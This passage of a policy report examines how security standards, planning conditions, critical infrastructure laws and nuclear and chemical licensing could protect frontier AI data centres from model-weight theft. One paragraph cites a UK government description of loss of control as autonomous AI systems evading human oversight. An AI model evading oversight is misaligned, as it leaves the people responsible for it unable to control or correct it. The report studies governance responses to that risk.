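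The IAPS study drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, and found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It recommends writing one in phases, starting with current best practice and moving up to protection against advanced state attackers. It also argues against leaving security to the market, because companies will probably spend too little on preventing model theft when some of the harm falls on national security and on their competitors.

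FAI worked from the text of the standards and IAPS from expert judgement, so neither study measures how well real sites are protected. Some operators may go well beyond what any standard requires, but FAI argues that they have to improvise and that outsiders have no consistent basis for checking the result.

### Has anyone written an AI data centre standard since?

NIST has begun developing the new technical standards for high-security AI data centres that the US government's AI Action Plan called for. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes its July 2026 workshop as part of that effort. The agenda covered construction, physical security and staff vetting, and included a talk by a speaker from the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for frontier AI data centres.

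Four days after the workshop, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It covers only the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage, and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. A law firm's note, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says that the draft implements the Action Plan's call for standards. That overstates the draft's role, because Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later guidelines, and it leaves out nearly everything that a siting decision could settle.

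It does help with the case that FAI set aside. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" at shared sites, where customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to guard against hostile code and hostile tenants. They also recommend building in testing, monitoring and compliance checks from the earliest stages of a data centre's development. They mean continuous computer monitoring rather than visits by inspectors.

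Comments on the draft closed on 25 September. By early December, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the news list on its NIST page included no AI data centre security standard.

In June, the European standards body ETSI (2026) released TS 104 033, a set of security requirements for the platforms that run AI training and inference. It covers platform functions, components, interfaces and services, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. There is still no official standard for the whole site, including its land, walls and guards.

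### How a voluntary standard gains force

Even a finished NIST standard would not bind AI companies by itself. Guo and Tomlinson's draft states that organisations outside government may use it voluntarily. A standard has force only if someone with leverage over the developer insists on it.

A customer can make certification a condition of its contract to rent space. The accountancy firm BDO notes that data centres without a recognised report may face hundreds of security questionnaires a year, which gives them a strong incentive to get one. This pressure is weakest where an AI company owns its training site and has no outside customers there.

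An insurer can refuse cover or charge more for a site that falls short of a standard. IAPS hopes that an AI standard would let operators prove their security to insurers and investors. But insurers care about losses they would have to pay for, which may include a burnt building or a halted business but probably not the harm a stolen model does to the public.

Some governments already require certification for data centres that handle public-sector work, according to TIA, and European buyers routinely use EN 50600. A government could buy AI services only from companies that train their models at certified sites. IAPS says export rules could also require certification, which would extend a standard to facilities abroad that need American chips.

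A law can require companies to comply and punish those that don't, including companies that do not need government customers. In a separate study based partly on existing US compliance regimes, RAND questions whether self-regulation is adequate when companies are under pressure to compete. It also warns that overly strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms. The risk to small firms matters less for the largest campuses, which those firms could not afford to build.

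A public body that leases land or grants permission to build might also cite a standard in its terms, if it has the legal power to do so.

### Training only at certified sites

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes making certification legally binding, with a new US regulator, the Federal AI Administration, approving frontier models in stages. A company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would first report its plans. Before training could start, it would need an authorisation covering the model's details, the timetable, the expected growth in capabilities, and checks that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. The regulator would then monitor the training and decide, after further tests, whether the company could release the model.

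The scheme borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves an aircraft's design separately from the factory that builds it. *Certified Safe* treats the model like the design and the data centres that train or run it like the factory. An AI company would therefore need approval for both the model and the site, and one certified campus could presumably be used for several models in turn.

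The analogy is limited because an aircraft factory makes copies of an approved design, while a data centre trains a different model each time and gets new chips every few years. A certificate would have to distinguish lasting features, such as walls and guard posts, from equipment that must be checked again whenever it is replaced. The regulator would also need a standard to certify against and an evaluation method that gives the same result whoever applies it.

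Grok 4 used an estimated five times the proposed threshold, but better methods could let a dangerous model stay below it. *Certified Safe* would therefore allow the regulator to cover smaller models because of their unusual designs or expected capabilities. A developer might then choose an ordinary site and learn only later that it needed a certified one.

*Certified Safe* also suggests that the scheme might at first require approval only before a model goes on sale, and add approval before training later, when theft becomes a greater concern. If site certification were also delayed, data centres built in the meantime would already have their walls and cable routes in place when the regulator assessed them.

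## What can planning authorities require of a data centre?

A developer cannot lawfully build without planning permission, so a planning authority is well placed to make a voluntary security standard binding. But planning law in both England and the United States governs land use, so an authority can impose many requirements on fences, entrances, noise and layout, and very few on what the computers do.

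### Conditions, agreements and call-in

The Town and Country Planning Act 1990 lets an English council attach "such conditions as they think fit" to a permission. The courts read this narrowly. In 1980 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a condition must have a planning purpose, relate fairly to the development and not be wholly unreasonable. Government policy now sets six tests, and a condition has to pass all of them:

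- It is necessary, which usually means that the council would otherwise have good reason to refuse permission.
- It is relevant to planning, so it deals with the use of land and its effects.
- It is relevant to the development in question and does not try to fix some older problem nearby.
- It is enforceable, so the council can detect a breach and the developer is able to put it right.
- It is precise enough for the developer to know what to do.
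- It is reasonable in all other respects.

Government guidance also discourages conditions that repeat what another law already requires, such as building regulations.

Councils can enforce a valid condition, and it also binds anyone who later buys the site. Council officers may enter the land at any reasonable hour to check for a breach. If they find one, the council can serve a notice that the developer cannot appeal, or ask a court for an injunction. Developers can appeal against the condition itself to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body. A condition that delays the start of work normally needs the developer's written agreement, and without that agreement the council may refuse permission.

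If a council forgets to include a condition in a planning permission, it can modify or revoke the permission until building work is complete, but it has to pay compensation. For a gigawatt campus, the compensation could be far more than any council can afford.

Some promises fit better in a section 106 agreement, a contract between the council and the landowner under the same Act. It can restrict how the owner uses the land, require particular activities there or provide for payments. A council may count the agreement in a scheme's favour only if it is necessary to make the scheme acceptable, directly related to the scheme, and fair in scale and kind. The Supreme Court took a strict view in 2019, ruling that a council could not give weight to a wind turbine developer's promise of a community fund. An AI company could volunteer yearly visits from safety inspectors, but the council probably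 could not treat the offer as a reason to approve the building.

A government minister can also "call in" an application and decide it instead of the council, usually after a public inquiry. Ministers do this sparingly, for schemes of more than local importance. The six tests still apply when a minister decides.

### How a data centre becomes a national project

The developer of a large data centre can ask to use the planning regime for nationally significant infrastructure, which also handles power stations and major roads, instead of applying to the council. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament describes this as a choice to "opt in". The developer sends a request under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008, and the minister may accept it only if the project is of national significance. If the minister accepts by issuing a direction, the developer must still apply for and obtain a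 development consent order before building, as the law firm CMS explains. The Planning Inspectorate examines the application for up to six months and makes a recommendation within another three, and the minister then has three months to decide.

The government opened this route before it had written a policy for it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), the responsible minister told MPs that the policy was still in development and that the regulations came first because a new policy statement can take time. CMS points out that the regulations set no size threshold, so developers had to argue from a general policy of 2013. *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction*, for example, makes a case much like one a warehouse developer could make. It describes a campus of about 300 MW with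 up to 240,000 square metres of space, six times an indicative threshold in the 2013 policy, and says the scheme would bring £2 billion of investment and about 400 jobs.

Several campuses have already taken the first step. In July, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government published a direction for one in *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford* (2026). A later notice, *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026), records a decision on a campus near King's Lynn, dated 2 December, about seven weeks after the developer's request. On the same day, MPs debated the loss of farmland and raised concerns about that scheme, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026).

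Under the national route, the council loses the final decision, but it can submit a report on local impacts, and it usually approves the later details and enforces the order. Building regulations still apply. *UK government gives data centers the ability to skirt building regulations* (Collins, 2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the route as a way to avoid local rules and council oversight.

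The national route may be stronger for security than the local one. A consent order contains "requirements", which work like planning conditions, and breaching one without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offence. The order can also cover more of the site, because the change allows a single consent for a data centre and its power plant, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains in *data centres and on site energy generation*. An examiner could then consider both together, which would help if a government ever wanted to specify how they shut down.

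The main weakness is that the developer chooses whether to apply to ministers or to a council. A company that expected tougher security terms from ministers could apply to a council instead, and ministers could prevent this only by calling in the application. Browne Jacobson notes a new power to direct projects out of the national regime case by case, so a project's size alone will not determine who decides it.

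### The draft National Policy Statement

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* on 28 October 2026, opening a consultation that runs until 8 January 2027. The statement would apply in England and guide the Planning Inspectorate and the minister, although decision-makers in Scotland and Wales might also take it into account. EconoTimes gives the threshold for the national planning route as 100 MW of rated IT load. The largest American sites would easily exceed that threshold, as would many data centres that never train a frontier model.

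A National Policy Statement has more legal weight than most planning policy. Once ministers have adopted it, they must decide applications in line with it, unless a scheme's harms outweigh its benefits or another legal exception applies. Until then, the draft is just one of the things they may consider.

The draft includes a presumption in favour of development consent, so the minister starts from approval and objectors have to show why a scheme should fail. Clark and colleagues report that national policy now also requires councils to give substantial weight to the need for data centres. These policies make it harder to win security measures by threatening refusal. They do not stop a minister from attaching such measures to a consent, and a developer who is confident of approval may not mind a few more requirements.

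The existing policy statement for energy projects shows how such a document can handle security. If a project has national security implications, the applicant consults government experts, including the National Protective Security Authority, the part of MI5 that advises on physical security. If the experts are satisfied with the design, they tell the minister, who does not need to examine the details. For a frontier training facility, the same process would involve people who understand the threat and keep drawings of guard posts out of a public hearing. The number of cases would also be manageable. Clark and colleagues report a government estimate that the UK will need about 6 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, about 4 more than it has now. Filling that gap would take about 40 sites of 100 MW each, or fewer if the sites were larger.

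Parliament has only just begun to scrutinise the draft National Policy Statement. On 4 December the National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee (2026), made up of MPs from seven select committees, asked for written evidence by 21 December on questions including whether 100 MW is the right threshold and whether the draft has a "robust framework" for identifying and reducing security risks. At the first hearing, due on 7 December, MPs are likely to ask about the presumption of consent, according to the agenda, *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). The witnesses come from techUK (the industry's trade body), a think tank, a public-sector hosting scheme, two energy system companies and the energy regulator. None is from a security agency, although later sessions could include one.

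The committee will recommend changes, and the House of Commons can still block the statement before ministers adopt it. Anyone who wants the statement to cover frontier AI therefore has a few weeks to say so. The requirements that matter most for a building's design would be easy to add now. The voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which HM Treasury published on the same day as the draft, also has a heading on strengthening Britain's security.

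### Three conditions put to the six tests

Suppose that a council is ready to approve the 1-gigawatt campus and a group of AI safety researchers proposes three conditions.

1. No data hall may come into use until the council has approved a perimeter security plan and the developer has built the fences, gates and guard posts in it.
2. The developer must provide a room beside the data halls for government AI inspectors and admit them at any time.
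3. Nobody may use the site to train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations.

The results below are analysis of how the tests would probably apply, as no court has ruled on these conditions.

| Test | Security plan | Inspectors' room and entry | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, with evidence of a threat to this site | No, while no law sets up such inspections | No |
| Relevant to planning | Yes | Doubtful | No |
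| Relevant to the development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforceable | Yes, by visiting | The room yes, useful inspection doubtful | Hardly |
| Precise | Yes, if drawings or a rated standard define it | Only if it names who may enter and why | Doubtful |
| Reasonable | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Probable result | Survives | Fails as drafted | Fails |

A council has good grounds to require a security plan because fences are themselves development, and planners already consider crime and malicious threats. The UK's designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure makes the need easier to show, but the council should still have advice about the particular site. A requirement to be "secure against foreign states" is too vague to enforce, but an officer can check that a fence has a stated height and a recognised resistance rating. The developer would fairly object to putting a detailed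 plan on the public planning register, so the council would need to publish a summary and keep the rest confidential.

The second condition resembles one often used in English planning permissions, which requires developers to let a named archaeologist onto the site to watch the digging and record finds. That access serves an accepted planning purpose, the protection of heritage. Access for AI inspectors has no such purpose in planning law, and no law yet gives them a job to do at the site. If Parliament created an inspectorate, the Act would presumably provide a right of entry, so a planning condition repeating it would be unnecessary. A condition reserving the room might still be justified, because a building's layout is a planning matter and space is hard to add later.

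The training limit fails more clearly. The same chips make the same noise and heat whether they train a model or answer customers' questions, so the number of operations has no separate effect on land. A council officer could not detect a breach without access to the company's records and the skill to read them. The limit would also be hard to word, since a company might train a model partly at another site or build on a model it had already trained.

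A council might try to stop a data centre from reaching 10^26 operations by limiting its electricity, which it could at least connect to noise or cooling. But the limit would have to be so low that it would also rule out most ordinary data centres. A rack of 72 chips uses roughly 100 kilowatts, so 100 MW of IT power supports about 72,000 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a round figure for recent hardware, the site performs 7.2 × 10^19 a second and would reach 10^26 in about 1.4 million seconds, or 16 days. A 10 MW site would need about 160 days, which is slow but possible.

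Moving the project to the national route would strengthen the case for the first condition and perhaps the second. If the final policy statement named theft of model weights as a security risk for nationally significant sites, a requirement to guard against it would have a clear planning basis. The move would help little with the third condition, because ministers normally apply the same tests to requirements in a consent order.

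### Zoning and permits in the United States

In the United States, a local government divides its area into zones and lists the uses it allows in each. Where it allows data centres "by right", officials check the plans against fixed rules for matters like height, noise and distance from the boundary, and cannot refuse a project because they dislike it. To bind such a project, a security rule would have to be in the local code before the developer applied.

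A conditional use permit, which some states call a special use permit or special exception, gives officials more say. The local board holds a hearing, judges the effect on the surrounding area and can attach conditions. It may be able to revoke the permit if the operator breaks them. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, stopped allowing them by right in 2025, so new ones need a vote of its elected board.

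In many states a developer and a city can also sign a development agreement, which protects the developer from later changes in the zoning rules. In return, the developer may promise things the city could not have required, such as building to a security standard or setting aside inspection space. But the agreement could prevent the city from applying a stricter rule a few years later, when it knows more about the risks, so any security terms would need a clause for updating them.

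The US Constitution limits permit conditions much as England's six tests do. When an authority demands land, access or money in return for a permit, the demand must have a real connection to the harm the project would cause and be roughly proportionate to it. The Supreme Court applied this rule to rights of entry in 2021, in a case about union organisers on Californian farms. It held that giving outsiders a general right to enter private property is a taking that requires compensation, but said that governments could still make health and safety inspections a condition of a permit. An AI inspection programme would have a better chance under that exception than under the English tests, provided that the authority could show that the site itself posed a danger. A small county would struggle to show this if its concern was that a model trained there might later help someone attack a city on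 another continent.

### Pauses on construction

A moratorium stops new approvals for a period, usually so that officials can study a problem and write rules for it. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. State law may be stricter. Virginia's counties have only the powers the state gives them, and in 1975 the state's supreme court ruled that Fairfax County could not freeze site plan applications. The issue has come up again because Loudoun County adopted a pause in September 2026 and a proposal for a moratorium in Virginia followed in October.

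Campaigners usually seek these pauses because of electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of land. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went further, proposing a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passed protections that include the safety of AI products. The proposal is not law. If it were, companies that wanted to build would have a strong reason to support a safety law, but also a reason to support a weak one if any law would end the pause.

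A moratorium does not restrict existing facilities. The owners of Colossus 2 and New Carlisle could keep training and upgrade their chips while a new competitor waited. A moratorium also gives developers a reason to apply before it begins, and before anyone has written the security rules.

Councils in England have no equivalent power to stop taking applications. If a council does not decide a major scheme within 13 weeks, or 16 weeks where the scheme needs an environmental statement, the developer can appeal as though the council had refused. In Scotland, which has its own planning system, the Scottish National Party's own council has passed a motion for a moratorium across the country, Adshead (2026) reports in *SNP council backs datacentre halt and creates Burnham dilemma*. The dilemma in the title is that the Labour politician Andy Burnham supports more power for the regions, while national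 policy treats data centres as critical infrastructure.

### Laws that protect a right to compute

Some American states have instead limited the government's power to restrict computing. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, government restrictions on people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. ALEC, an organisation that drafts model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, has since adopted a version for other states to copy.

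The Act recognises the prevention of nuisances from physical data centre infrastructure as a compelling interest, so a county could still act against noisy generators. It could probably require a perimeter fence too, since a fence doesn't affect how the owner uses the computers. The training limit would be very hard to defend. The county would have to prove that the danger was real and that no milder rule would deal with it, which means winning an argument about frontier AI that specialists have not settled. Inspections would fall between the fence and the training limit, depending on how much they disrupted the work.

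Such a law binds the state's own authorities but does not override an Act of Congress. It matters most while there is no federal scheme, because a developer who wants few controls could then favour a state that has promised not to impose them.

### Should local authorities do this work?

The case for using local planning powers is largely practical. The powers already exist, officials know how to enforce them, and they use them before construction begins. A council can also require a guard post without relying on any theory of AI risk being correct. A national AI regulator might take years to create, and in the meantime developers will fix the layout of campuses that may operate for decades.

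Councils may lack the expertise to judge a data centre's security. The government plans a national team of AI data centre planning experts to give them direct advice and grants, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. But the team is meant to help councils process applications, which requires different knowledge from working out how a spy could get into a data centre. Advice from the security agencies, on the model of the energy policy statement, would be better, because a council would then only have to check that the developer had built what the specialists approved.

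One-off decisions are a harder problem because two councils could require different fences for identical campuses, and a developer could take its next project to whichever council required less. Standard conditions in national policy would remove much of this variation within England. In the US, where zoning is local and the states disagree about whether to restrict computing at all, there is currently no prospect of similar standards.

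Developers also worry about delay, reasonably, because AI companies are competing to open sites within a year or two. But a well-drafted perimeter condition can require compliance before the first data hall opens rather than before work starts, so builders and security advisers can work at the same time. Delay becomes serious when an authority sets a vague condition and then spends months deciding whether the developer has met it.

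Security could also become a pretext. Opponents who have lost the argument about farmland or water might cite the security of model weights instead, and a county could set a security standard that no one can meet. Officials who favour a project can also misuse security, by withholding documents that residents need in order to object. A peer raised a related worry in the House of Lords when the national route opened, asking what guarantee communities would have of "real and effective opportunities" to comment once the government had removed compulsory consultation (Parallel Parliament, *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate*, 2025).

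The tests of necessity and precision protect fairly well against the first kind of misuse, because an authority has to give reasons and a developer can appeal. They protect less well against secrecy, because residents cannot easily challenge a plan they have not seen. A workable rule would be to publish everything that affects the neighbours, such as the height of the fence, the lighting and the traffic through the gates, and to withhold only what would help an intruder.

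## How do critical infrastructure and hazardous-site laws tie building to security and inspection?

A council can require a fence, but it depends on others to judge whether the fence is strong enough, and it has little power to tighten its requirements after a site opens. For power stations, chemical works and other sensitive sites, governments give both tasks to specialist regulators. Critical infrastructure laws are starting to do the same for data centres, but they mostly apply once a centre is running, whereas nuclear and chemical rules apply before construction begins.

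### What the UK's 2024 designation did

Critical infrastructure means assets whose loss would seriously harm essential services or national security. The UK government added data centres to its list in September 2024, the first new entry in nearly a decade according to CMS's *Resilience / Cybersecurity*. A team of officials began to monitor threats to the sector, and operators gained closer contact with security agencies and help coordinating with emergency services during a crisis.

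The designation was an administrative decision that gave operators no new duties and officials no right to enter a site. In March 2026, the government's policy paper *Data centres* acknowledged that data centres still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

The policy paper's main example of the danger is an outage. Two data centres serving an NHS trust failed in the July 2022 heatwave, which took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. A facility used only for training AI models could stop for a week without affecting patients. The reason to protect it is what someone could do with a stolen or uncontrolled model, and the designation was not made with that in mind.

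### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

A Bill now before Parliament would add legal duties by amending the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which already apply to sectors such as energy, water and transport. The version ministers introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), covers data centres with a rated IT load (the maximum power available to their computing equipment) of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if they serve only their owner's business. The 1-gigawatt campus in England would be far above both thresholds.

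In August, Baroness Kidron proposed an extra test, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, include a smaller data centre if an incident there would significantly affect the economy or daily life. A test based on harm could be useful for a small building that holds a backup copy of a frontier model's weights.

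Ofcom would supervise the sector day to day. Operators would have to register with it, take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems, and report serious incidents. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, enter and inspect premises, and order interim security measures. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Crowell & Moring's *The UK's Cyber Security & Resilience Bill at a glance*. For a company the size of Amazon, 4% would be many billions of pounds.

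Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) says that an operator must send the National Cyber Security Centre a short notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. If a technician found a hidden device in a rack and the incident qualified, Ofcom would also receive both reports by these deadlines. The government's policy paper says that the duty would also cover near misses, meaning incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. These reports would help other sites to prepare, but they would arrive too late to stop a theft that takes a few hours.

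Operators would also have to warn affected customers. The UK government's *Incident reporting* notes that they don't have to do this at present. At a leased campus the customer may be the AI company, in which case the landlord would have to tell it about a break-in that might have exposed its models.

The strongest power, in Part 4 of the Bill, would let a minister direct an operator to act if a threat to network and information systems poses a risk to national security. Complying would take priority over the operator's other duties, and inspectors could check that it had complied. A minister could probably make a data centre disconnect a compromised system, but it is less clear that the power would cover a model that behaved dangerously while every computer worked as intended.

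The Bill's main limitation for frontier AI is that it defines a data centre service as providing a building with power, cooling, security and space for computers. Its duties therefore fall on whoever provides the building. At a site like Abilene, that would be the landlord, which would have to protect the systems its own service relies on, such as door controls and cooling. The landlord would not clearly be responsible for model weights on a tenant's machines.

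Ministers have since looked for ways to regulate the AI companies themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government was considering how the regime could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Within days the government tabled a new clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. It could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for instance, an energy company or a data centre used the developer's model.

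Smith objects that ministers introduced such a wide power late, with little time for debate, and that it could delay British access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Her account also suggests that a company could train a dangerous model in Britain and stay outside the clause until an essential service started to use the model, because the clause would reach developers through their customers.

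The Bill is close to becoming law. The Commons first passed it on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's list of its stages, and considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. MPs rejected one change, amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98, as Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The Lords are due to respond on 7 December. After royal assent, ministers must still make regulations before the data centre duties apply.

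### Data centre laws elsewhere

NIS2, one of two European Union directives on the subject, covers cyber security and already applies to companies that provide data centre services. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of a serious incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* describes the UK Bill as reflecting the key elements of NIS2, but the two differ on private facilities. The preamble to NIS2 excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, so the directive might not cover a developer that trained only its own models in its own building, whereas the UK's 10 MW threshold would.

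The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals more fully with physical attack, calling for fences, access controls, perimeter monitoring and background checks on staff. But it exempts digital infrastructure from those duties because NIS2 is supposed to cover the sector, including the physical environment of its systems. A European data centre therefore has to manage physical risks under a law mainly about computer networks, although member states can impose stricter rules.

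Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 applies to data centres that store or process data for government, or for other critical infrastructure where the data is important to the business. Because coverage depends on whose data a site handles, a site used only to train its owner's models could fall outside the Act, however large it was. Covered operators must plan for physical, staff, supply chain and cyber risks, and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. In an extreme case, if the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with a cyber attack, the government can authorise its signals intelligence agency to alter or disconnect the computers itself. Few laws now in force come closer to a power to shut down a data centre during an incident. Using it on a training cluster would require people who understood the cluster, and equipment that could stop it safely.

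Singapore has gone further towards licensing data centres. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill in October. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that data centres needing at least 10 MW for their computing equipment will require an operating licence. Licence holders will have to physically secure their sites, plan for disasters and report serious incidents. Officials are still working out the details. Some MPs asked whether the rules would drive investment to neighbouring countries, a serious concern for any country that acts alone.

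The United States has no comparable general law. Federal policy lists information technology among 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but listing brings mostly voluntary guidance and help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A 2022 Act set a 72-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents and left CISA to write the rule on who must comply. Data centres with federal customers may have stricter duties under their contracts.

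| Law | Data centres in scope | First report of a serious incident | Strongest power over a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Bill (not yet in force) | 1 MW and above, or 10 MW if used only by the owner | 24 hours | National security direction from a minister |
| EU NIS2 | Medium and large companies that sell data centre services | 24 hours | Inspections and binding instructions |
| Australia's 2018 Act | Those handling data for government or critical infrastructure | 12 hours | Government intervention in a cyber attack |
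| Singapore's 2026 law | 10 MW and above | Still to be set | Operating licence |
| US federal law | No general category | 72 hours, for those CISA's rule covers | No general power |

None of these laws requires a developer to show, before building, that a site can be defended against a foreign state. Nuclear and chemical regulators do examine sites at that stage, but usually for other dangers.

### Licensing a nuclear site

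A company that wants to build a nuclear power station in England needs a development consent order from a minister, discharge permits from the Environment Agency, and a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The consent and the licence can come in either order. At Hinkley Point C, ONR granted the licence in November 2012 and the minister gave consent in March 2013. At Sizewell C, the minister gave consent in July 2022 and ONR granted the licence in May 2024.

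The choice of site comes first. British policy has long limited how many people may live around a new reactor, since an accident would endanger those nearby and they might need to evacuate. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required an exclusion area around the reactor, where the operator controls all activity and can remove anyone, with a low population zone beyond it. The dose at the edge of the exclusion area must stay below a set limit in a postulated accident. Another of the NRC's siting criteria is closer to what a frontier AI regulator might want: the characteristics of the site must allow adequate security plans to be developed. (President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations in May 2025. The American details here are from the rules under which the existing plants have operated.)

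A British nuclear site licence belongs to one named company, which cannot transfer it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the design and whether the company has the organisation and staff to run the site safely. It attaches 36 standard conditions to the licence and can add or change conditions at any time, without paying the compensation that a council would owe for modifying planning permission. During construction, the company must stop at hold points, such as the first pour of concrete for a safety-critical structure or the arrival of fuel, until ONR agrees that it may continue. The conditions also allow ONR to direct the company to shut down any operation on the site.

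Inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) have a right of entry, and each site has a nominated inspector who visits regularly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at operating plants. The plant must give them rent-free office space, with about 250 square feet (23 square metres) suggested for a site with one reactor, and the office must be private enough that staff cannot see or overhear their work. Inspectors who have passed the security and safety checks get the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. A requirement to provide an inspectors' room would be hard to justify as an English planning condition, but it is routine in American nuclear law because Congress gave the NRC responsibility for regulating the plants.

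### The design basis threat

Nuclear security planning starts with a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. The NRC's public version includes a violent assault by several well-trained teams, help from an insider, a vehicle bomb and a cyber attack. The number of attackers and their weapons are secret. In Britain the government sets the threat, the operator writes a security plan to meet it, and ONR decides whether to approve the plan.

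This method would fill a gap in the data centre standards, which let each operator choose what kind of intruder to plan for. Two companies assigned the same official threat would have to meet the same test, and the regulator could update the threat as attackers improved.

At least once every three years, the NRC also tests a plant's security with a mock attack. The attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the guards try to stop them. American plants hire their own guards and must normally have at least ten armed responders available at all times. Filling ten posts around the clock takes 1,680 working hours a week, or 42 full-time guards before allowing for holidays and sickness.

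Britain instead uses an armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, to guard nuclear power stations and other civil nuclear sites, and the operators pay for it. The Energy Act 2023 allows the force to protect other sites in the interests of national security, with a minister's consent. A remote AI campus in Britain might therefore be able to pay for an armed police unit under existing law, although the force would need to recruit and train more officers. Private guards in Britain generally cannot carry guns, so a company could not simply copy the American arrangement.

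American nuclear operators need not design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defending against those is the military's job. SL5 assumes this kind of attacker, although one working mostly in secret. A design basis threat for a frontier training facility would have to divide the defence between the company and the state. The company could be responsible for stopping thieves, insiders and small armed groups, while the state dealt with missiles and helped to vet staff. Without this division, a company might have to prepare for attacks that no private business can defeat, or the government might discover after an attack that each side had relied on the other.

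### Consent for dangerous chemicals

Britain controls the presence of dangerous substances separately from the building that holds them. Suppose a company wants to keep 30 tonnes of chlorine at a new plant. Because that exceeds the controlled quantity of 10 tonnes, the company needs hazardous substances consent, usually from the local council, as well as planning permission.

The council must consult the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency. HSE calculates the risk to people nearby, and the council decides whether to grant consent. HSE cannot veto the decision, but councils rarely go against its advice. If the council grants consent, HSE draws three zones around the site. For a toxic gas, the boundaries are typically where a person's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. Councils then consult HSE before they allow new buildings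 in the zones. HSE may accept a small workplace close to the plant but advise against a school in the same spot. If a council intends to approve a scheme against that advice, HSE can ask ministers to call in the application.

At 25 tonnes of chlorine, the plant also reaches the upper tier of Britain's major accident rules, which implement the EU's Seveso III Directive. The operator must submit a safety report and wait for the regulators' conclusions before it starts to build. It must also prepare emergency plans for the site and supply information for plans covering the surrounding area. Under the directive, inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they have set a different schedule based on risk. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit the plant from operating.

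A gigawatt campus could come under the same rules because of the diesel it stores for backup generators. The generators use about 0.26 litres per kilowatt-hour, so running the whole campus would take about 260,000 litres an hour, or roughly 220 tonnes. The threshold for diesel is 2,500 tonnes, enough for about 11 hours of full backup. A developer that stored more would need hazardous substances consent, and inspectors would gain a right of entry under the accident rules. They could use it to check the tanks but not to examine a training run.

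Hazardous substances consent also ends if control of part of the land passes to another person, unless someone has already applied to continue it. Under a similar rule for data centres, a developer would have to go back to the regulator when it let a building to a new AI company, a change that planning law does not usually regulate.

### The American programme that lapsed

British chemical rules concentrate on accidents, whereas the US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, dealt with deliberate attack and theft. The standards applied to sites that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical, so they did not control where sites were built. Each site reported its holdings to CISA, which assessed the risk and placed the most dangerous sites in four tiers. These sites had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan covering matters such as the perimeter,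 deliveries, staff vetting and cyber security. CISA inspected a site before approving its plan and returned later to check compliance.

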